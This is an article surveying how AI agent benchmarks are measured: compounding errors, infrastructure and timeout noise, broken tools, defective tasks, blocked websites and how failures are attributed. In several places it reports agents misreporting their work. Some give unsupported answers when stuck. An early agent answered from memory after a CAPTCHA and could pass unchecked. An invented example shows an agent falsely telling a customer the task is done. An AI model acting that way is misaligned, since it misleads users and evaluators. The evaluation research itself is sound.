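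Some steps are also much harder than others. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. A separate model call chose each move from the current position alone. Errors were very rare on most moves, but on the larger puzzles o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

Voting among several answers didn't help on moves where the model usually gave the same wrong answer. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved 20% of puzzles needing 195 moves but 100% of puzzles needing 224, a result that length alone can't explain. When Pushkin and Abbé let o4-mini work out several moves ahead, which gave it a chance to notice a contradiction, its success on the 195-move puzzle rose from 0% to 76%.

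Average accuracy can hide a step that an agent always fails. If an agent does 99 steps perfectly and always fails the hundredth, its step accuracy is 99%. The formula then predicts a 37% chance of success (0.99^100), but the agent never completes the task.

Agents sometimes do worse than the formula predicts and sometimes better. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. On tasks about four times as long as the short ones, Qwen3 30B succeeded 22.2% of the time, while the formula predicted 33.0%. But the ten-model average fell only from 76.3% to 50.5%, while the formula predicts about 34% (0.763⁴). Some agents probably repaired errors, or the extra steps in the longer tasks were easier.

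### Why success curves can't settle the question

Task length is often easier to measure in human time than in steps. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a task can take a person before an agent's success rate falls to 50%. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute the task would take a person. By the same compounding formula, the task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50%.

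METR had found a larger difference in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), where the task length at which agents succeeded 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than the length at which they succeeded 50% of the time. Ord later revised his view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that agents become less likely to fail per minute as they get further into a task.

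Zhao proves that such curves don't support that conclusion, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% error rate per step and the other half have 10%. At the first step, 5.5% of runs fail. After 20 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have already failed, and only about 2.2% of the remaining runs fail at the next step. The overall failure rate falls even though the rate within each task is constant. The same kind of curve could appear even if the rate rose within each task. To measure how the rate changes within a task, evaluators need to score intermediate steps, ideally with the same steps placed in tasks of different lengths.

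### How much a running sum resembles agent work

Many jobs involve carrying a number from turn to turn, such as a tally of refunds. But a booking agent can usually look up the current booking, whereas the running-sum task gives no sign that the model's total is wrong. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that real agents also choose among many actions, may have several correct plans, and can sometimes undo mistakes.

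*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows how much the harness can help. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed 400 records one by one while keeping a count and flagging repeats. The count was never wrong in the 8,000 steps. In a follow-up, Serval raised one count by 10, and the model kept counting from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Those later updates would be correct by Sinha and colleagues' measure, even though every total was wrong. When a reminder of the true count came before each message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

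Inserting irrelevant text before each record caused counting errors in all 20 runs. Even without this text, the error rate for flagging repeats rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after step 200, partly because some of the earlier records were by then much further back. A single per-step accuracy figure for the whole task would have hidden the difference between counting and flagging repeats.

Models can carry exact values through real tool calls as well. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, an algorithm that turns text into a 32-character code. Tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four large numbers through 196 dependent calls, and one wrong digit would spoil the result. With the provider that worked best, 21 of the 34 runs that produced a code got it right.

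Another 71 sessions produced none, including some development runs that the researchers had aborted. The success rate is therefore between 20% and 62%, which under the simple formula means 99.2% to 99.8% accuracy per call. The errors were unevenly spread, with seven long runs skipping the same eight rounds of the algorithm. Success fell sharply when the harness removed the model's earlier reasoning. Clearing the history may remove old mistakes from a model's context, but it can also remove notes the model needs.

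Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in existing records of failed agent runs. They counted cases where the annotations described an agent repeating its mistakes or misjudging its progress because of earlier output. They estimate that failures resembling self-conditioning make up roughly 20% of all failures on GAIA, which asks questions that need research and tools, 48% on ALFWorld, and 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

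These estimates show that the pattern is common among failures, but not how often past errors caused it. An agent may repeat a search because the task is hard and it has no better idea, and it might have done the same with no earlier errors in its history. To measure the effect, a tester could copy an agent's run partway through, plant a mistake in one copy's history while leaving the environment unchanged, and compare how often each copy succeeds.

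## Failures of tools, servers and the tests themselves

Some errors in live tests come from outside the agent, such as a server crashing or a website not responding. They lower the score just as the agent's own mistakes do. A plan-only test largely avoids these errors because it doesn't carry out the plan, so they make the gap between planning and acting look larger.

| Source of failure | Example from the flight change | Should it count against the agent? |
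| --- | --- | --- |
| Infrastructure failure | The test server runs out of memory and ends the run just after the agent holds a seat | Usually not, unless the agent's own choices used up the memory |
| Tool failure | The flight search returns errors, but the airline's timetable page still works | Yes, if the agent had a permitted alternative |
| Task defect | The checker accepts only the 13:40 flight, which is full | No |

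As with harnesses, testers disagree about the last column partly because buyers care about the result regardless of what goes wrong, while researchers comparing models want to exclude anything the models could not influence.

### Too little memory

Terminal-Bench runs each command-line task in a container, an isolated workspace with its own share of a computer's memory and processors. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the public leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of which were unrelated to the model's ability.

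The cause was how Anthropic's servers enforced memory limits. Each container has a guaranteed amount of memory and a limit at which the system kills it. Terminal-Bench recommended one figure for each task, and Anthropic's servers used it for both. If that figure is 2 GB and the agent starts a program that usually needs 1.8 GB but briefly needs 2.1 GB, the system kills the container and the run ends. With the same guarantee but a limit of 6 GB, the program would finish. The provider behind the public leaderboard tolerated such brief peaks.

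Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, using the same Claude model, harness and tasks each time.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate, compared with strict enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The recommended amount (strict) | 5.8% | |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No significant change (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

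Overall, errors fell by 5.3 points and success rose by 6, but the runs saved from crashing do not account for the whole gain. Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount removed most of the errors without significantly raising success, because most of the runs that had crashed were going to fail anyway. Removing the limit altogether cut errors by only another 1.6 points but raised success by almost 4. Even if every run rescued by this last change succeeded, more than half of that rise came from runs that had not been crashing. The extra memory let agents use methods that would not otherwise have worked.

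For example, one task involves fitting a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some models first install a large set of data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, the container runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. A plan-only test would probably accept either approach.

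Anthropic considers tight and generous resource limits equally legitimate, since tight limits reward efficiency and generous ones reward making good use of resources. That seems right, but it means a run killed for lack of memory isn't always an infrastructure failure. The failure is at least partly the agent's if it loaded a huge file it didn't need.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repairs need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, giving agents five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic also saw scores rise with more memory when it ran Terminal-Bench with several of its own models, but it did not rigorously test other companies' models.

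Leaving crashed runs out of the score doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 47 of 100 runs succeed and 6 crash. The score is 47% if the tester counts the crashes as failures and 50% if the tester drops them. If most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway, as in Anthropic's experiment, 47% is closer to the truth. Rerunning the six is better than either method if something outside the agent caused the crashes.

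Whether crashed runs are excluded or counted as failures matters more when crashes are common. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyzed how Terminal-Bench runs fail and excluded roughly 27% of runs because of infrastructure errors such as provider outages, failed logins and crashed containers. If 60% of the remaining runs had passed, counting the excluded ones as failures would have lowered the success rate to 44%.

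### Running out of time

Time limits raise the same question as memory limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs had hit the time limit. The share of failed runs that hit the limit was 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code harness and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI, but the two harnesses ran different models. The checker still grades whatever the agent has left behind when time runs out, and 11.8% of the runs that hit the limit passed.

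With the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own harness. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had mainly made the models slower, so they looked less capable than they were under the standard limit. Speed still matters for tasks with deadlines, such as rebooking a passenger before boarding closes.

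Terminal-Bench's maintainers treat the time limit as part of the test. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) explains that they asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit their results with the correct limits. After the new run, OB-1 returned to first place on the leaderboard.

In August 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers tried to reduce the effect of resource limits in version 4.0. They followed Anthropic's method of running tasks with plenty of spare resources, then choosing limits that did not affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which frontier models rarely or never reach. The maintainers also repaired 19 tasks and removed 8, including two that models refused to do and two whose solutions had become public.

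Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the maximum length. A refusal comes from the model, so counting it as a failure is reasonable if the request was legitimate. Overlong responses are harder to classify. Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes hit the length limit in its leaderboard run, which used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. But the maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows longer responses and might have prevented some of these errors.

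### A harness that misplaced every click

Faulty tools can end a run, but they can also make a capable model look careless. *WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an example from preparing an agent for a competition on live websites. The organisers had given every team starter code written for a different model. The code took a screenshot 1,920 pixels wide and treated the model's click positions as coordinates on an image of that size. But the service running Claude Opus 4.6 shrank the image to about 1,440 pixels wide before passing it to the model.

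Every click therefore landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the left and top edges of the page. If a button was 800 pixels from the left edge, the model located it at 600, and the harness clicked at 600 on the full-sized page. In the run's record, this looked like an agent repeatedly clicking on empty space.

On 24 tasks, the version with corrected click positions succeeded 20 times, compared with 8 before. It included other changes, but Han attributes most of the gain to the corrected positions, because the misplaced clicks had kept the agent trying until it ran out of steps. Over four submissions to the competition, the official score rose from 31.0 to 57.0 with the same model. Some of that rise may reflect ordinary variation between runs on live sites.

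Such a fault should count against a company's product if the company sells the model and harness together, but it is a flaw in the test if the organisers supply the harness to compare models.

### Finding another way when a tool breaks

A capable agent can sometimes work around a broken tool. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions, which the agent had to search for suitable ones. Every question had at least two separate solutions, such as a single function and a pair of functions that together gave the same answer. In one condition, the researchers disabled a function the agent tried to use but left another solution working. The agent received a message saying that the function was unavailable and to try another.

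| Model | All functions working | With a function disabled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |

Disabling a function lowered the agents' accuracy by 19 to 30 points. The agents received a clear error message but struggled mainly to find a replacement. In 53–66% of the failures, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 only three functions, so that it didn't need to search, disabling one lowered its accuracy only slightly. Larger models answered more questions correctly but coped no better with the loss of a function. All of these models are older, and the researchers tested reasoning models only in preliminary experiments.

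*PlanBench-XL* tested newer models on longer tasks. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, wrote 327 retail tasks, such as finding out the status of a refund, with 1,665 tools. Even the shortest solution to each task takes between five and nine tool calls, and the agent has to find the tools by searching. The researchers then blocked some of the tools on the working routes by replacing them with one of the following:

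- a tool that returns an error message
- a tool that returns a wrong value without any warning, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund
- a tool that does something similar but different, such as looking up the order status instead of the refund status

At least one working route always remained. GPT-5.4's results show how much the length of that route mattered:

| Condition | GPT-5.4's accuracy |
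| --- | --- |
| No tools blocked | 51.90% |
| One working route left | About 30% |
| Only the longest working route left | 11.36% |

Broken tools explain only part of the drop from 51.90% to 11.36%. Nearly half of the drop appears only when the remaining route is also the longest, and longer routes are harder even when every tool works. Separating the two effects would require giving agents the same long route with no blocked tools nearby.

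Tools that failed silently did the most damage. When a tool returned an error message, no agent used the message as data in a later call. When a tool returned a wrong value, GPT-5.4 passed that value to another tool in 55.9% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 75.5%. An agent should notice an obviously wrong value, such as "tuna" for a refund status. But a real booking system might return yesterday's seat count, which looks normal, and it would be unfair to blame an agent for believing that count if it had no way to check it.

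Models also differed in what they did once they were stuck. With tools blocked, GPT-5.4 said it could not find the answer in 80.6% of its failures, although it had been told that every task was solvable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave an unsupported answer in 65.9% of its failures, and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept searching without result in 85.1%. All of these count equally as failures in an accuracy score, but a customer would much prefer an agent that admits it is stuck to one that tells them about a refund that doesn't exist.

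Whenever an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times, but most models gained less than 5 points. In failed runs with blocked tools, 71.1% of the calls that made no progress came after the agent had already found at least one tool that would have helped. The figure was 78.0% when no tools were blocked, so agents have a general weakness in choosing tools, even when none are blocked.

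### When the plan is right and the site is down

In both of these studies, the researchers made sure that another solution existed, so it is fair to count a failure against the agent. On the open internet, there may be no other solution. *LiveAgentBench* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 374 tasks based on questions that people had posted online, mostly in Chinese. The paper describes runs in which the agent planned the steps correctly but failed because a website had shut down or a tool could not read an audio or video file. People doing the same tasks rarely had such problems. They solved 69.25%, and Manus, the best agent, solved 35.29%.

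The most detailed figure is for AWorld, an open-source agent framework that ran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solved 15.51% of the tasks. *LiveAgentBench* gives 11.76% both as the share of all tasks that AWorld failed because of instability and as the share of AWorld's failures that instability caused. Only the first matches a whole number of tasks, 44 out of 374.

Li and colleagues blame instability for most of the 8.34-point gap between AWorld and the average agent product, but their own numbers make this doubtful. Excluding the 44 unstable tasks, AWorld solved 58 of 330, or about 18%. At that rate, it would have solved about 8 of the 44 and gained only about 2 points. To close the gap, it would have had to solve 31 of them. Instability may also have harmed runs that didn't fail outright, but the 44 unstable tasks (11.76% of the total) don't by themselves explain AWorld's low score.

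The agents in this test used their own built-in tools, so a video reader that crashes is a fault in the product, even if the underlying model planned well.

### Tasks that reject correct solutions

Nobody argues that an agent should lose credit because the test is wrong. Such faults can be common, though, even in a carefully checked benchmark. People and language models had reviewed the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 before its release, and testers had tried to cheat their way past the checkers. Buchanan and colleagues still found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some tasks had more than one:

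| Defect | Tasks affected | What went wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The instructions and the checker disagree | 16 | One checker required a database file to stay exactly the same, which the instructions did not mention |
| The task changed after release | 12 | Software packages, web pages or online services that the task relied on had changed |
| The environment is inadequate | 8 | In some cases the reference solution or the checker itself reached the memory limit |

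The researchers used AI agents to collect evidence and suggest repairs, then left the decisions to the benchmark's maintainers. This human check was necessary because only 57% of the tasks the AI workflow flagged were among the 28 repaired.

The repaired tasks became Terminal-Bench 2.1, and Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on both versions. Scores rose by as much as 12 points, with the largest gain for Claude Opus 4.6 in the Claude Code harness (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The order of the agents hardly changed. The rank correlation between the versions was 0.958, where 1 means the same order, and no agent moved more than three places.

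Together, the 28 repairs raised the average score by about 4 points, and five tasks account for most of that. The average pass rate on `polyglot-c-py` went from 5% to 80%, because the old checker had been rejecting valid solutions. Some tasks became harder to pass. On one, the average fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because the old version had a fault that gave credit for wrong answers.

The two weakest agents scored lower on the repaired version. Buchanan and colleagues point out that 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard, so making them solvable did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks.

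A stable ranking can reassure people choosing between agents, but it doesn't help much in measuring the gap between planning and acting, which depends on the live score. If an agent writes valid plans for 70% of tasks and scores 50% on a faulty live test, the gap looks like 20 points. If repairing the test raises the live score by 12 points, the gap is only 8 points. Plan-only tests can also have wrong reference answers or unclear instructions, but a change in a software package is much less likely to break them.

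People can disagree about how to repair a benchmark. The AI company Z.ai had earlier published its own corrected version. Where the instructions didn't match the checker, Z.ai changed the instructions to state what the checker required. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the checker to accept any correct solution. They objected that stating the checker's requirements gives away part of the solution. Z.ai also reported that repairing the environment without changing the instructions raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%.

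Terminal-Bench is probably not unusual in having defective tasks. Buchanan and colleagues applied the same method to 34 randomly chosen tasks from Harbor-Index, a collection drawn from 29 other benchmarks. Human reviewers confirmed defects in 12 of the 14 tasks it flagged and found others it had missed. However, Harbor-Index was still in development, and converting the tasks to a common format may have introduced some of the defects.

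### Websites that change or turn agents away

WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 real websites, has more than 75 tasks with fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in January 2024. Many of those dates have passed. Testers usually move them forward, but *Emergence WebVoyager* points out that the new date affects the difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar one month at a time. Its version of the test sets each date a fixed number of days after the run.

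Recorded answers go out of date too. *DynamicMCPBench* (2026) measured this on MCP servers, which are online services that offer tools to language models in a standard format. Its software repeated the calls from 246 recorded solutions without using a model. Among the 938 calls that could be compared with the recordings, nearly all of those that differed had succeeded but returned a new result. Broken tools may be more common than this suggests, because the comparison leaves out another 320 calls, about a quarter of the combined total, that failed for reasons the software could not identify.

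Many websites also try to keep automated visitors out. Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, ran a web agent based on the small model Qwen3.5-4B on all of WebVoyager, where it scored 60.3%. They then excluded 107 tasks:

- 48 that other research groups had already dropped as impossible
- 43 on the Cambridge Dictionary website, where 93% of runs ended with the agent reporting a bot check
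- 16 with outdated wording

The same runs scored 69.2% on the remaining 536 tasks, 9 points higher than on the full set. The effect was much smaller on Online-Mind2Web, where dropping 20 of the 300 tasks because of blocked sites raised the score from 25.7% to 26.1%.

Excluding tasks can also make a test too easy. The judge accepted the agent's work on 17 of the 107 excluded WebVoyager tasks, so either the judge was wrong or some of those tasks were possible. *Emergence WebVoyager* similarly criticizes the developers of the web agent Browser Use for removing 55 tasks as "impossible" when many were only difficult.

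A tester can even cause the blocking. Pham-Dinh and colleagues noticed more bot checks as they sent more requests from one address. On Online-Mind2Web, they therefore ran only one task at a time on each site and waited two minutes before the next. Two teams testing the same agent could get different scores because one sent requests faster. The problem will probably get worse, since *TimeWarp* predicts stricter bot defences. According to Snorkel AI, the makers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 dropped a task that involved downloading a YouTube video because the site's defences kept changing.

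Researchers have not agreed on how to score a blocked run. *Emergence WebVoyager* compared 11 published WebVoyager results, of which three counted CAPTCHAs as failures and eight came with no explanation of how CAPTCHAs were scored. CAPTCHAs could be counted as failures because agents will meet them in real use. But sites use CAPTCHAs to stop automated visitors, so an agent that gives up is arguably behaving properly.

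*Emergence WebVoyager* allows a person to solve a CAPTCHA if the task depends on that site, and allows the tester to repeat a run if the failure clearly had an outside cause. Failures caused by bugs in the agent don't qualify for a repeat. These rules are sensible for comparing agents, but the resulting score overstates how often an agent would succeed without human help.

A blocked site can also lead to a false success. An early version of Han's agent answered from memory when it encountered a CAPTCHA. If the remembered answer is right, a test that checks only the answer will pass an agent that never reached the page.

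## Deciding whether the plan, the execution or the environment failed

A low live score doesn't show which part of the system caused the failures. To find out, testers can read the trace, or full record, of each failed run and label the cause. They can also replace one part of the system with a correct version, run the tasks again and see how far the score rises.

Labelling the errors in failed runs requires no new runs and identifies specific faults to fix, but the labeller has to guess whether a run would have succeeded without the error. Replacing the suspect part with a correct one tests this directly, but it requires more runs, and someone has to supply the correct part.

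### Finding the first failed subtask

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, labelled 142 failed traces containing 3,656 turns of interaction. The runs came from GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3 on five kinds of task: airline bookings, shop orders, file management, customer records and medical records. The researchers worked as follows:

1. They mapped each tool call that a task requires to a subtask, such as retrieving the customer's reservations.
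2. They split any subtask that combined several operations. Changing a reservation became two subtasks, judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and then making it.
3. They recorded which subtasks depend on which.
4. In each failed trace, they found the first subtask that the agent got wrong and took it as the cause. They ignored mistakes that the agent corrected without affecting the result.
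5. They put that failure into one of six categories.

Splitting the subtasks separates errors that need different fixes. An agent that tries to exchange a ticket after check-in has misjudged the rules, while one that leaves the flight number out of an allowed exchange has made an execution error.

For GPT-4.1, the counts add up to 53 failures:

| Group | Category | Example | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
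| Exploration (gathering information) | Navigation | Retrieves only part of a patient's records | 13 |
| | State awareness | Believes it is in a different folder | 3 |
| Exploitation (using information) | Processing tool output | Miscalculates an average | 14 |
| | Breaking domain rules | Changes a protected booking, or refuses an allowed change | 4 |
| | Following user instructions | Creates the right file with the wrong text | 7 |
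| Resource exhaustion | | Runs out of turns or tokens | 12 |

Exploration accounts for 30% of the failures, exploitation for 47% and resource exhaustion for 23%. The exploration share was similar for GPT-4.1 mini (27%) and o3 (29%).

The percentages for individual task types are less reliable. Song and colleagues attribute 88% of GPT-4.1's failures on shop orders to exploitation and 45% of shop failures to resource exhaustion, which can't both be right if each failure has one cause. Their counts are 6 and 5 out of 11, or 55% and 45%.

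These categories describe what the agent did wrong, but the fault doesn't always lie with the agent. Ten of GPT-4.1's 11 medical failures were navigation failures, often because the tool returned only part of a patient's records by default and the agent didn't realise. These count as agent errors, but the tool was partly at fault because it gave no warning that records were missing. Failures from running out of resources are just as hard to attribute, because they depend on the limits the researchers set (20 turns and 20,000 tokens) and on tools that could return more than 200 customer cases at once.

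A label can also misdescribe what the model can do. When an agent got an average wrong, Song and colleagues gave the model only the list of numbers and asked again, and it consistently answered correctly. They conclude that the other material in the agent's context had distracted it, so it would have been wrong to label the failure as an inability to calculate averages.

### Repairing one fault exposes another

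Song and colleagues then changed the environments but not the agents. For example, they made the medical tool show how many records existed and how many the agent had retrieved. GPT-4.1's navigation failures on medical tasks fell from ten to zero, but its total failures on those tasks fell only from 11 to 5. The agent now gathered more data, and four runs ran out of tokens. A fifth run failed because the agent broke a rule.

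Over all five kinds of task, GPT-4.1's failures fell from 53 to 32, while failures to follow the user's instructions rose from 7 to 11. Some of that rise may be ordinary variation between runs. A rise would also be expected when only the first failure is labelled, because an agent that fails at step 2 never reaches step 6, where it might have failed too. Eliminating a category that contains 30% of the failures may therefore reduce the total by much less than 30%.

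### Counts that look comparable

Other researchers have sorted failures differently. In *ElderBench*, Zhan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested phone agents on requests collected from 28 older adults in China, such as "The sound is too low, I cannot hear it." They read the traces of all 63 failures by one agent, AutoGLM, on 130 live tasks.

Xue, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Continual Learning for Environment Adaptation of Computer-Use Agents*, sorted the failures of a small model they had trained on office and scientific software. They give only percentages, but these would fit 270 failures, about the number implied by the model's success rates on the 376 test tasks.

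*Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) examined a computer-use system with separate parts for planning, choosing actions and locating things on the screen.

| Study | Failures labelled | Largest categories | Visual or grounding errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | 53, by GPT-4.1 | Exploitation 47%, exploration 30% | No separate category |
| Zhan and colleagues | 63, by AutoGLM | Intent and capability limits 57.1%, planning and state tracking 33.3% | 3.2% |
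| Xue and colleagues | About 270, by a trained Qwen3-VL-8B | Knowledge and planning 37%, stopping too early 30.4% | 11.9% |
| Agashe and colleagues | Failures on a subset of OSWorld | Planning | Relatively low |

The two planning figures, 33.3% and 37%, measure different things, so their closeness does not show agreement. The 37% includes cases where the agent didn't know which buttons and functions a program has. The 33.3% includes cases where the agent repeated finished work or carried on after reaching the goal, and Xue and colleagues count repeated actions in a separate category (11.5%).

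The largest ElderBench category also mixes agents that misread a vague request with agents that kept searching for a function the phone didn't offer. Xue and colleagues attribute only 7.0% of failures to misunderstanding the task. A lower figure is unsurprising because their tasks came from standard benchmarks, whose instructions are usually more explicit.

Agashe and colleagues report that planning errors had become the most frequent kind, whereas earlier studies named grounding as a main cause of failure. Planning's share of failures can rise without agents getting worse at planning. If a system fails 60 tasks through grounding and 40 through planning, and better grounding fixes 40 of the 60, the same 40 planning failures go from 40% of the total to 67%. Agent S2 used specialised grounding models, so a system without them could easily show the older pattern.

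None of these counts involves a frontier model from late 2026. AutoGLM has about 9 billion parameters and the Qwen model has about 8 billion, and Agent S2 got its best results with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### One run with several defensible labels

In an invented run, the customer has checked in for the 08:05, but the agent never looks this up, so its plan leaves out cancelling the check-in. The agent holds a seat on the 16:20 and sends the exchange, which the system refuses. It sends the same exchange three more times, then tells the customer that everything is done.

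| Scheme | Label | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Song and colleagues | Exploration | The first missed subtask was looking up the check-in |
| Zhan and colleagues | Planning and state tracking | The agent left out a necessary step |
| Xue and colleagues | Knowledge and planning, repeated actions, or stopping too early | All three fit, but the scheme allows only one |

Part of the difference is whether a failure is attributed to its first cause or its final one. Lu, Li and Huo (2025), in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, give an example from their 104 failed runs with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. An agent looked for a column whose name contained an extra space and got an error. It then tried to retrieve the whole row, got an empty table, and kept failing until it reached the limit on rounds. Lu and colleagues classify reaching this limit as a failure of "response generation". Under the first-failure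 rule, the cause would be the earlier mistake with the data.

A tester can record both the first error and the event that ended the run instead of choosing between them. For the invented run, these would be an unchecked precondition and a false report of success. Recording both is more useful to a developer, who could add a check before the exchange or before the final message.

### How far labellers agree

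Automatic judges can agree closely with humans on whether a run failed. Zhan and colleagues found 93.08% agreement between their judge and human verdicts on AutoGLM's live runs, and Xue and colleagues found 93.7% for their own judge on 288 runs. Neither figure measures agreement on why a run failed.

There is less evidence on that. Lu and colleagues had three people summarise the causes separately and then discuss them until they agreed, but the final list doesn't show how often they disagreed at first. Even on the simpler question of whether agents had followed their plans in household tasks, two people agreed only weakly.

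Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *TRAIL*, had four people with software experience annotate 148 traces from research questions and software repairs. *TRAIL* describes agreement between annotators as high, based on a separate set of 63 traces. The annotators marked every error they found, 841 in total or 5.68 per trace. They did not have to make the hardest decision, which is picking one cause.

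Counting every error creates a different problem, because the most common errors may not be the ones that make a run fail. Formatting errors and ignored instructions made up 353 of the 841 errors (42%), but about 44% of the errors in the wider group that includes them had a low impact. The researchers also added restrictions to the software tasks, such as limits on output length, partly to provoke errors. The 42% share is therefore a poor estimate of how often such errors occur in ordinary use, and an even worse estimate of how often they cause failure.

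Deshpande and colleagues also tested whether language models could do the labelling. They measured joint accuracy, which credits a model only when it identifies both the location and the type of an error. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on the research questions and 5.0% on the software repairs. Three of the eight models couldn't fit the software traces into their context. Current models may do much better, but a tester who uses one should first compare its labels with people's on a sample.

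### Replacing one part of the system

A replacement experiment asks whether the agent would have succeeded if one part had worked properly. Testers can replace several parts:

| Replacement | What the tester supplies | What a higher score suggests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supplied plan | A correct plan, from a person or a known solution | The agent's own plans were holding it back |
| Supplied grounding | A person or program that finds the object the agent describes | The agent chose sensible actions but aimed them badly |
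| Perfect execution | A person or program that carries out the agent's own plan | The plan was good enough |
| Removed user | Full control and a full description of the problem | Dealing with the user was difficult |

To check the environment, the tester can replay a known correct solution without an agent. If the replay fails, the problem is in the infrastructure, a tool or the task itself, not in the agent's plan or execution. The tester then has to find out which one.

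The limited success of web agents with human-written plans came from an experiment of this kind. τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark introduced by Barres, Dong and colleagues in 2025, combines a supplied plan with a removed user. In its telecom tasks, the agent can look up and change the customer's account, but only the simulated customer can operate the phone, for instance by turning off aeroplane mode. The researchers compared three conditions:

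- In the normal condition, the agent has to find the fault and talk the customer through the repair.
- Without a user, the agent receives a description of the problem and operates the phone itself.
- With a supplied plan, the agent knows the correct actions but still has to get the customer to perform some of them.

The gap between the normal condition and the one without a user estimates how much agents' scores drop because they have to work through another person, and the gap between the normal condition and the one with a supplied plan estimates how much they drop because agents have to work out what to do. Agents did significantly worse with a user than without one, so some failures that look like poor problem-solving come from communication. But removing the user changes more than one thing, because the agent also no longer has to get the details of the problem from the customer.

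Zhan and colleagues rewrote 100 user requests as short, explicit instructions, without changing what was asked, and ran two agents again on the same tasks. AutoGLM's successes rose from 37 to 61, and Qwen3-VL-Flash's from 23 to 46. The 95% interval for AutoGLM's gain is 14 to 34 successes, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

Vague language may not explain the whole gain. Eighteen of the 100 requests were already "clear and explicit" by the researchers' own classification, and rewriting helped with those about as much as with the rest:

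| Requests | AutoGLM, before and after | Qwen3-VL-Flash, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Already clear (18) | 5 to 9 | 3 to 7 |
| All others (82) | 32 to 52 | 20 to 39 |

Both agents gained 22 points on the clear requests and 23 or 24 on the others. If vagueness were the whole problem, they should have gained little on the clear requests. Rewriting a request in the style of a benchmark instruction may therefore help an agent even when the original was easy to understand, though eighteen tasks are too few to be sure.

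### Why separate gains don't add up

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, with these invented results:

| | Agent's own execution | Perfect execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent's own plan | 42 | 80 |
| Correct plan | 50 | 100 |

The agent fails 58 tasks. A correct plan alone recovers 8 of them, and perfect execution alone recovers another 38. The remaining 12 need both, because the agent's plan is wrong and the agent could not have carried out a correct one either.

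| Tasks | Was the agent's plan good? | Could the agent execute a correct plan? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | No | Yes |
| 38 | Yes | No |
| 12 | No | No |

This breakdown assumes that neither repair makes the agent fail a task it would have completed, and that the two repairs, applied separately, never rescue the same task. If the second assumption is wrong, more tasks need both repairs. For example, if 3 tasks could be rescued by either repair, the two applied separately would rescue 43 different tasks, not 46, and 15 would need both.

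Some interaction between planning and execution is normal when success requires both. The agent writes a good plan on 80% of tasks and can execute a correct plan on 50%. If these were independent, it would complete 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of tasks using its own plans, close to the actual 42%.

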